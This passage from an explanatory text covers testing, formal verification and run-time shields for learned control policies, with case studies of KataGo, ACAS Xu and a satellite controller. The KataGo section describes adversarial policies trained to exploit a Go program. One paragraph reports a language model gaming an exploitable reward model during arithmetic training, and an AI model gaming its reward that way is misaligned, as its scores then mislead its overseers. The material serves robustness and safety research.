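
Random testing spends most of its runs on situations the policy handles easily. Adaptive stress testing gives a second learner the task of finding failures. It treats the search as a Markov decision process and uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely trajectories that end in failure, as *ROBOGATE* (2026) explains. The second learner controls the surroundings while the vehicle's policy stays frozen. At each step it chooses a disturbance x, such as a person stepping out or a missed scanner reading, and looks for:

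$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

P is the probability of each disturbance in normal operation. Suppose the vehicle hits a person who steps out (one chance in 100) just as the scanner misses a reading (one in 50). The probability of that combination is one in 5,000. Suppose three missed readings in a row also cause a collision. Their probability is only one in 125,000, so the second learner should report the first combination. The probability of that combination is only a lower limit on the total failure rate, because the vehicle may fail in many other ways.

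Zolfagharian's method, STARLA, uses an evolutionary search instead. It starts with recorded episodes, recombines parts of them, and uses machine learning to estimate which new episodes are likely to contain a fault. It then runs the most likely ones to check. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, STARLA found more faulty episodes than random testing.

Simpler methods rely on assumptions about where failures lie. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes adaptive random testing, which spreads tests widely on the assumption that failing cases cluster together. The paper's own method also prioritizes the values the tester expects to be hardest, such as a high speed and a short distance. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for varied settings in which policies fail, so that one easily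 found weakness doesn't take up the whole search.

None of these searches gives a failure rate, because they deliberately favour bad situations. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws situations x from a distribution q that makes dangerous ones common, then weights each failure by how much rarer that situation is in normal use:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}_i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

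Suppose a rack hides a person at one crossing in 10,000, and the vehicle fails at one in five of these crossings and never elsewhere. The true failure rate is one in 50,000, so 10,000 random tests have an 82 per cent chance of finding no failures. If the simulator instead hides a person at half of the test crossings, 10,000 tests would produce about 1,000 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 1,000 × 0.0002/10,000, which is one in 50,000, with a standard error of about 3 per cent of that value. Random testing would need about 56 million runs for the same precision, about 5,600 times as many.

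The gain is this large because the tester already knew where the vehicle fails. If the vehicle also fails when somebody wears a reflective vest, and the simulator has no vests, the estimate omits those failures and its small standard error does not reflect the omission.

Coverage measures help testers find such omissions by showing how much of the possible behaviour the tests have reached. The vehicle's coarse table has 24 states, which a few hundred trips might cover. But a failure may depend on the order of events, and 24 states allow 576 sequences of two and almost eight million sequences of five. Many of these sequences are physically impossible, so testers can't aim for 100 per cent coverage. Coverage also depends on how testers group the states, and passing a test in one state does not guarantee passing it in the rest of the group.

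### Beating a superhuman Go program

In games, the worst situation is an opponent who plays to a policy's weaknesses. A policy's exploitability measures how much such an opponent could gain. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as:

$$\text{exploitability}=\frac{(b_1-u_1)+(b_2-u_2)+\dots+(b_N-u_N)}{N}$$

Here N is the number of players, and u is a player's expected payoff when everybody follows the policy under test. b is the same player's expected payoff from switching to the best reply while the others keep following the policy. A score of zero means that no player could gain by switching.

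A computer can calculate exploitability exactly for small games. For larger ones, researchers freeze the policy and train an opponent against it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, in this way. The opponents won about 1.0 per round against an early version of Solly and less against later ones. This method gives only a lower limit on exploitability, because a stronger opponent may exist.

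In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues applied the idea to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines per move, called visits, determines how strongly it plays. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

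The researchers trained their adversary against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not read the network's parameters. Because the adversary began with random parameters, it first played early, weak checkpoints of KataGo and then stronger ones with more search.

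The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's computing budget. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such early passes, and KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same adversary.

By the 3/n rule, 1,000 games without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but only against the opponent used in those games. The researchers trained a second adversary, which won all 1,048 of its games against the defended program playing without search. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

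The second adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its method to beat KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their targeted search.

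KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others: alternating nine rounds of training between an attacker and a defender, and replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives their results, those of Wang and colleagues, and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defences.

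| Version of the program | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
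| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against attacks that the program had trained on. After nine rounds, for example, the defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier attackers. The defences also made new attacks harder to train, and extra search sometimes helped a great deal, as in the fall from 81 to 4 per cent. But none stopped every newly trained attacker. One attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

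A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Three of the intermediate defenders in the nine-round experiment seemed robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The final attacker later beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

A Go program's worst-case strength can be far below its average strength, as news reports from 2026 show. In July, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start in each game to beat KataGo 2–1, with KataGo given 20 seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won by avoiding fights and securing territory, 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reported. In August, the former champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving the programs a nine-stone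 head start. He also said he would have beaten AlphaGo in their match had he known of this weakness, 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported, though nobody has tested that claim.

Similar results have appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a reinforcement learning agent to attack a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks at its weakest point by 96 per cent, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new agent then found another weak point, which accounted for most of the successful attacks on the retrained network.

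Warehouse workers are not trying to make the vehicle crash, so its failure rate in use should be far lower than an adversary's success rate. The Go results matter most where someone profits from a failure, as a rival might with a trading policy. They also show that a high average score, even a superhuman one, doesn't rule out a simple situation in which the policy nearly always fails. Ruling that out requires a formal proof that covers every situation in question.

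### From the simulator to the robot

Developers run most of these tests in simulators, which are faster and safer than real trials. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in real trials. OpenAI measured it in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), where a robot hand had to turn a block to one target position after another without dropping it. Trials were capped at 50 successes. The policy's median was 50 successes in simulation and 13 in ten trials on the physical hand, where results ranged from 1 to 50.

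That policy had trained in simulators with randomly varied friction, weights and other properties, a technique called domain randomisation. A policy trained without this variation had a median of 0 on the physical hand. Randomisation made the policy work on the physical hand, but left a large gap between simulated and physical performance that simulator tests alone would not have revealed.

A simulator can also match the real system in typical cases but not in extreme ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with made-up figures for network delay. The median delay is 14 in the real system and 15 in the simulator, but the longest is 50 in the real system and 32 in the simulator. A vehicle that brakes safely only with delays of up to 40 would pass every simulated test but fail at the longest real delay. The textbook recommends checking the simulator against real data on extreme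 cases, and adding stress tests with sensor noise, late readings, worn batteries and sudden crowds.

If the vehicle makes 300 trips in the real warehouse without a failure, the 3/n rule supports a failure rate of at most 1 per cent there. This limit is far weaker than the one from three million simulated trips, but it doesn't depend on the simulator being accurate. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that collision rates from its driving simulator cannot replace validation in real vehicles.

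### Estimating a new policy from old logs

A developer who wants to replace the vehicle's policy may have thousands of logged trips from the old one. Off-policy evaluation uses these logs to estimate how the new policy would perform before it drives anywhere. With μ for the old policy, π for the new one and Gᵢ for the return of trip i, the basic estimate is:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right]G_i$$

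This is importance sampling again, applied to the vehicle's actions instead of its surroundings. A trip that the new policy is twice as likely to produce as the old one counts double. The product in brackets is the ratio that corrected the replayed logs in the two-route example, and it requires the same overlap between the two policies' actions.

The estimate gets much less precise as trips get longer, because the ratios multiply. Suppose the old policy drives on or slows down with equal probability at each crossing, and the new one slows down 80 per cent of the time. The ratio is 1.6 whenever the log shows the vehicle slowing down and 0.4 whenever it shows it driving on. These average 1, as they should, but their squares average 1.36. Over T crossings, the average square of the product is 1.36 to the power of T. Even if every trip had a return of exactly 1, the variance of each trip's contribution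 would be:

$$\mathrm{Var}=1.36^{T}-1$$

For a standard error of 0.1, the developer needs 36 logged trips if each has one crossing, about 2,100 if each has ten, and about 475 million if each has 50. With long trips, a few logs with enormous weights almost entirely determine the result.

Some refinements reduce the variance. The developer can weight each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it was received, since later actions can't have affected it. Capping the largest ratios also reduces the variance, but it biases the estimate. A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction of the return and uses the weighted logs only to correct the model's errors. It is accurate on average if either the model or the action probabilities are right, and its variance is low if the model's errors are small.

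In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) used the same kind of correction where checking outcomes takes a lot of resources. A language model trained on arithmetic with an exploitable reward model fell from 82 to 32 per cent accuracy. When the training program checked 5 per cent of the answers and used them to correct the reward model's scores, accuracy reached 98 per cent, as high as when it checked every answer. Wang also proves that some checking is unavoidable when the score available without checking would be the same whether the policy succeeded or failed, because no amount of unchecked data can then support a guarantee.

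For the warehouse, old logs are most useful when the new policy differs only slightly from the old one and the trips are short. They don't help with the most dangerous change, which is driving through an occupied crossing without slowing down. If the old vehicle always slowed down there, its logs contain no examples of this, so the developer has to test the new policy at those crossings in a simulator or with a dummy in the aisle.

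## Proving properties and enforcing limits at run time

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only a sample. For the warehouse vehicle, a developer might want to prove that the network gives slowing down a higher score than driving on whenever the scanner reads "occupied", for every speed up to 2 metres per second and every distance up to 10 metres. A program called a verifier analyses the network and either proves the property, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample) or runs out of time.

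Such a proof is about the scanner's readings, so it doesn't cover a person the scanner cannot see. It also holds only if the vehicle always takes the action with the higher score. If the policy draws its actions at random, the developer would have to prove a limit on the probability that the vehicle drives on.

### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a tiny network takes two scaled readings, x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5. It computes y, the margin by which it prefers slowing down:

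$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+0.2$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The developer wants to prove that y is always positive.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a lowest and a highest value through each step of the calculation. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and so does its ReLU. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. The bounds on y are therefore −0.3 (0 − 0.5 + 0.2) and 1.2 (1 − 0 + 0.2), which do not prove that y is positive.

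The true minimum is 0.2. The lower bound is below this because it combines the smallest value of one ReLU with the largest value of the other, and no input produces both. The ReLU of x₁ − x₂ is 0 only when both readings are 0.5, and the other is 0.5 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.5.

A verifier can close the gap by splitting the input region into boxes and bounding y in each one separately. Halving both ranges gives four boxes. The lower bound on y is 0.45 in the two boxes with x₂ below 0.25, but still −0.05 in the other two. Halving both ranges again in those two gives eight smaller boxes, where the lowest bound is 0.075. Together with the two boxes already settled, that makes ten boxes covering the whole region, and y is positive in all of them.

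Tighter bounds need fewer boxes. Linear bounds keep track of how a value depends on the inputs. Over the whole region, the ReLU of x₁ + x₂ − 1 never exceeds 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.25, and the other ReLU simply equals x₁ − x₂. Therefore:

$$y\ \ge\ 0.5x_1-1.5x_2+0.45$$

The right-hand side reaches its minimum of −0.05 when both readings are 0.5. After one cut at x₂ = 0.25, similar linear bounds give minimums of 0.37 and 0.03. Both are positive, so two boxes are enough to complete the proof.

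The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every range once gives 4 boxes for two inputs, 32 for five and more than a billion for 30. A verifier can instead split on whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, because the network is linear once all the signs are known. In the example, only one ReLU's input changes sign, so two cases are enough. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, many of the signs stay the same throughout a small region, and good bounds let the verifier settle large groups of cases at once. A small decision tree has far fewer cases, which makes readable policies easier to verify.

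### What verifiers can handle

The best verifiers combine linear bounds with repeated splitting and run on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main track. The table gives its results for some of the networks.

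| Network | Inputs | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Generator of road images | 5 | 0.5–68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifier with 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

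A large network can be practical to verify if it has few inputs. The taxiing controller uses camera images, but the verified network includes an image generator that takes only four numbers as input. The proofs therefore cover only the images this generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others. The classifier proofs cover only tiny changes to particular pictures. The success rates also depend on which questions the organisers and participants chose, since the classifier set left out the easiest ones.

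Verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers. The competition does not yet require proofs that another program can check, although the organisers name this as a long-term goal. Until then, an auditor could run two independent verifiers and replay any counterexample on the network.

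### From one decision to a whole trip

A proof about single decisions doesn't rule out a collision, because the vehicle may slow down whenever the scanner reads "occupied" and still be too close to stop in time. To cover a whole trip, the verifier also needs a model of how the vehicle moves and what the people around it may do.

Reachability analysis computes all the states the vehicle could reach. It begins with a set of states, bounds the actions the policy could take there, and uses the model to find every possible next state. It repeats this for each step and checks whether any set includes a collision. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates in this way between bounding the network and computing the physical system's next states.

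Small errors in the bounds can grow from step to step. Suppose a version of the vehicle sets its own speed and covers half the remaining distance to an occupied crossing every second. If it starts between 4 and 6 metres away, it will be between 2 and 3 metres away after one second and between 1 and 1.5 metres away after two. A verifier that bounds distance and speed separately finds a speed between 2 and 3 metres per second. It subtracts 3 metres of travel from the shortest distance and 2 metres from the longest, which gives a range of 1 to 4 metres after one second. After two seconds, its range is −1 to 3.5 metres, so it reports a possible collision that cannot happen. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* reduces such errors by describing the controller and the motion in the same mathematical form, which preserves more of the connection between them.

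Formal methods are improving. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that its tool CLIPPER solved more problems from a 2025 competition on neural controllers than the best earlier method for systems that move in discrete steps. But Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), who tested a learned spacecraft controller, write in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that formal methods are still limited to small state spaces and short time horizons.

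### Certificates without a time limit

A certificate can cover a trip of any length. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state and must satisfy three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}B(s)&\le 0 &&\text{for every starting state}\\ B(s)&>0 &&\text{for every unsafe state}\\ B(s)\le 0&\Rightarrow B(s')\le 0 &&\text{for every possible next state } s'\end{aligned}$$

A vehicle that starts at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state.

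If the vehicle brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v. A natural barrier function for an occupied crossing is therefore B = v²/4 − d, where d is the remaining distance. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle needs 1 metre to stop. Driving on for a second covers 2 metres, so the third condition allows it only if the vehicle is at least 3 metres away. If the network drives the vehicle on when it is 2.8 metres away, the proof fails, and the vehicle would indeed be unable to stop in time.

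A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. Its value is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. For the vehicle that keeps halving its distance to the target, that distance is a Lyapunov function.

For more complicated systems, researchers can train a second network to act as the certificate. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) describes training this network with a verifier that searches for a state that violates the certificate's conditions. Training continues with each counterexample until the verifier finds no more.

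The number of state variables is the main limit on verification. The control tasks in the 2026 competition had between two and six. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports success on six systems, but also reports that the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

Certificates also depend on the model of motion. One competition included 80 claims that a network could stabilise a simulated drone. The two best verifiers settled all of them, proving 68 and refuting 12. However, a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of flight represented the drone's motion. The 68 proofs hold for that approximation, and a real drone may move differently.

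### How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre

The best-documented case of an optimised policy becoming an aviation standard is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of mid-air collisions. ACAS Xa is for airliners and ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe its history in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which uses hand-written rules. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and chooses the mildest manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Simulations suggest that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply. But as traffic grew, it produced too many unnecessary alerts, and engineers found it hard to predict the effects of changing a rule.

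The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a Markov decision process. For ACAS Xu's horizontal manoeuvres, the state consists of the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory. A collision has a very large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one. Because the designers supplied the transition probabilities themselves, they could compute the policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible collisions:

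$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Q has the same meaning as in Q-learning, except that it counts costs instead of rewards, and c is the immediate cost. The result is a table with a cost for each pair of state and action. In each state, the aircraft takes the action with the lowest cost in the table.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert. If an alert would lower the collision risk from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, the expected penalty is 5 without an alert and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 with one, so the system alerts. If an alert would lower the risk only from 0.05 to 0.01 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.5 without an alert and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with one, so the system stays silent.

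The same calculation explains why, in an example that Katz and colleagues plot, the system gives no advisory in some states just before a collision. Neither climbing nor descending can prevent the collision from those states, so an alert would only add a penalty. The best policy would therefore violate a rule such as "always alert when a collision is imminent".

Sensors do not reveal the exact state, so the system averages the costs over the possible states, weighted by probability. If there is a 70 per cent chance of a state where climbing costs 10 and a 30 per cent chance of one where it costs 100, climbing has an expected cost of 37. The system computes the expected cost of each of the other actions in the same way and picks the action with the lowest one.

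### Replacing the tables with networks

ACAS Xu's horizontal logic has five tables, one for each possible previous advisory, and each table covers almost 90 million states. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) put the size of each table at 944 megabytes, which is a lot for a small aircraft's computer. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate an early version of the tables. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and the nine that replace one table take up about half a megabyte.

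These networks raised a new problem for certification. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (2017) points out that no number of simulations can show that a continuous network never gives a wrong advisory. The paper introduced a verifier and used it to check properties of the networks, including one that requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

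The ten original properties became a standard benchmark. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. Some originally took days or never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of just under two minutes per question, proving 139 and refuting 47.

However, a network can satisfy such properties and still be a poor copy of the table. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states that required no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states that required a turn. An overall accuracy figure would mostly reflect the states that required no manoeuvre.

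Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables themselves, and four of them failed on at least one table. When that happens, an auditor has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong. Proving that a network satisfies the property doesn't answer that question, because the property may not describe what the system should do.

### Collisions in the closed loop

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested whether the networks prevent collisions. To make the problem as easy as possible for the networks, they assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

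Their method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network, so one run of the network covers a whole grid cell. They started from every near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. They then worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led there. If this search reaches a state where the aircraft are still outside the system's range of about 18 kilometres, the system can fail from a normal start.

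The search found such cases in less than a minute, and the original, unrounded networks also failed in them. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are far apart as network inputs.

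Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies to the system with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to round its inputs the same way for the proof to cover it. They found a collision at 964 feet per second in the system with the original networks.

Simulation would probably have missed this collision. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft began at different altitudes and approached the same one. About seven ended in a near collision, and in all of them the aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less.

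One remedy is to keep part of the table. The developer runs the network on every state in the table and stores the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. These stored advisories, called a safety net, override the network in flight. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) treats the table as the specification, so checking every entry tests the network exhaustively against that specification. According to Boniol and colleagues, however, adding the safety net increases the memory needed from half a megabyte to at least 65 megabytes.

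Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a binary decision diagram instead of using a neural network. A binary decision diagram is a kind of decision tree that stores identical branches only once. Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and gives exactly the same advisories as its table. To check a property, a program searches for states that meet the property's conditions but receive a forbidden advisory. The diagrams leave out the scores of the other advisories. ACAS Xu needs those scores when it faces several intruders, so the diagrams currently support encounters with only one.

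### How the table became a standard

The table is the version of the logic that became a standard. Katz and colleagues describe how ACAS Xa was developed and approved. The designers built a model of aircraft encounters from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. They then spent 15 months alternating between running simulations and adjusting the logic. Crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of flight tests. A further nine-month evaluation in normal operations across the country showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft needed changes.

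Regulators, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and aircraft operators discussed the results in joint committees of RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European standards organisations. EUROCAE's *ED-256* (2018) is the resulting standard for ACAS Xa and a related version for special operations, Xo. The standard for ACAS Xu, RTCA's DO-386 (2020), is 1,935 pages long. Besides meeting the standard, manufacturers need equipment approval and then airworthiness approval for each type of aircraft before the system can be installed. The US aviation regulator has issued the order that governs the equipment for ACAS Xa and Xo.

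Several factors made approval easier. The table is fixed and finite, so every manufacturer can implement the same policy and test it against the same entries. An update means loading a new table and repeating the validation. The system's task is also narrow. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists only 16 advisories besides "clear of conflict". The system issues them after flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep aircraft apart, and on airliners a pilot carries them out. Regulators also had decades of experience with TCAS and could compare the new system with it.

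Regulators used the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, and did not require a proof that collisions are impossible. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system and 100 do with it. The risk ratio is then 0.1, even if the system caused 20 of the 100. The ratio can therefore hide failures such as Bak and Tran's case of the aircraft that turned back into the intruder's path.

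### Shields and backup controllers

If nobody can prove that a policy is safe, a developer can add a shield to block its unsafe actions. A program builds the shield from a written safety rule and a model of the environment. It first marks every state in the model that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which no action is certain to avoid the marked states, and repeats this step until it finds no more. During use, the shield allows only actions that keep the agent out of the marked states.

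The guarantee does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it still holds after retraining and under policy churn. But the program has to search the whole model, which quickly becomes too large. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) speeds up the search by splitting the model into connected parts and building their shields in parallel.

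Hobbs and colleagues describe a broader approach called run-time assurance. A monitor checks each command from the policy before it reaches the machine. If the command is unsafe, the system either switches to a trusted backup controller or changes the command just enough to satisfy the safety rule.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle approaches an occupied crossing at 2 metres per second and its faulty policy keeps driving on. An intervention could go as follows:

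1. At 4.5 metres, the policy proposes to drive on. The monitor predicts that the vehicle will be 2.5 metres away after one second. It needs 1 metre to stop, so the monitor allows the action.
2. At 2.5 metres, the policy again proposes to drive on. The vehicle would then have only 0.5 metres left, so the monitor rejects the action.
3. The backup controller brakes. The vehicle stops after 1 metre, with 1.5 metres to spare.
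4. When the scanner reads "clear", the monitor accepts the policy's next proposal to drive on and returns control to it.

A filter would change the command instead of replacing the controller. With u for the commanded speed, B for the barrier function and f for the model that predicts the next state, it solves:

$$\min_{u}\ (u-u_{\text{policy}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad B\big(f(s,u)\big)\le 0$$

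At 2.5 metres, the filter would lower the speed from 2 to about 1.74 metres per second, assuming the change takes effect immediately. After one second the vehicle would be 0.76 metres away, just enough to stop from that speed. Filtering interferes less with the vehicle's work, but it leaves almost no margin for error.

### A learned controller in orbit

Hobbs and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning controller on a small satellite in low Earth orbit. The controller chose where the satellite should point, and a conventional system turned the satellite. The aim was to keep a sensor pointed within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

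Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the type of processor used in the satellite, and eight with a copy of its attitude-control board. The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands. They also showed that the controller issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between them.

In orbit, the controller kept the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun throughout the test. As the Sun neared the target direction, the controller turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds the sensor was no longer within 30 degrees of the target. After the flight, the team reran the simulations from the actual starting conditions, and the satellite's orientation had usually stayed within 5 degrees of the simulated one.

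The researchers also applied a watchdog, a statistical model that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the controller will meet its requirements. Its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the sensor left the permitted range, which would have been enough time to warn an operator or switch controllers. This was only one scenario, and it resembled the simulations used to build the watchdog.

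The controller avoided the Sun, as it had been trained to do. Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of the separate safety guardrail to a later paper, so the flight is evidence for the controller and the test programme but does not show how well the guardrail works.

### The cost of intervening and the ways it fails

Every unnecessary intervention by a shield reduces performance. In the original warehouse example, driving on had a return of 8.1 and slowing down 6.6. If a shield needlessly slows the vehicle at one empty crossing in ten, the average return falls by about 2 per cent. If it has to slow the vehicle at every crossing because somebody may be hidden behind any rack, the average return falls by 19 per cent. Designers can reduce this loss with better sensors or a more accurate model. Relaxing the rule would also reduce it, but would increase the risk.

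A shield used during training prevents collisions while the vehicle explores, but the vehicle then never receives the −50 penalty from which it would have learned to slow down by itself. The auditor should therefore test the policy in a simulator with the shield switched off, to find out how much safety depends on it.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop from full speed instead of 1. A monitor designed for a dry floor would let it drive on from 3 metres away, leaving it only 1 metre to stop in. A model of human behaviour can also be wrong. The aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS relies on pilots following its advice, but before the mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew followed conflicting instructions from air traffic control instead. Pilots' procedures give priority to TCAS.

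A late switch can have the same result even if the model is otherwise right. If the brakes respond half a second after the command, the vehicle travels another metre at full speed. The intervention at 2.5 metres would still stop the vehicle with half a metre to spare, but a vehicle that the monitor has allowed to come within 1 metre would enter the crossing. The monitor's prediction has to include the longest possible delay, which the developer has to measure on the actual vehicle.

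A shield also enforces only the rules that somebody wrote down. The warehouse shield could stop the vehicle before a crossing but leave it blocking a fire exit, or brake it so hard that a cart behind hits it. Neither outcome would violate the rule about occupied crossings, so a formal proof that the shield enforces that rule would still be correct.

Monitoring a system in use can reveal missing rules. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they recommend a manoeuvre. Regulators and researchers collect these reports and look for problems in the logic, the procedures or pilots' training. The warehouse could likewise record every intervention and what happened in the seconds after it, including behind the vehicle.

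## What certification schemes ask of a learned policy

Proofs, test results and a shield's intervention records each cover part of a policy's behaviour. Before the policy goes into service, somebody has to decide whether this evidence is enough for the intended use. For ordinary software, certifiers decide largely by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Nobody can trace a learned policy this way, so regulators and safety researchers have proposed other kinds of evidence.

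### From requirement to code to test

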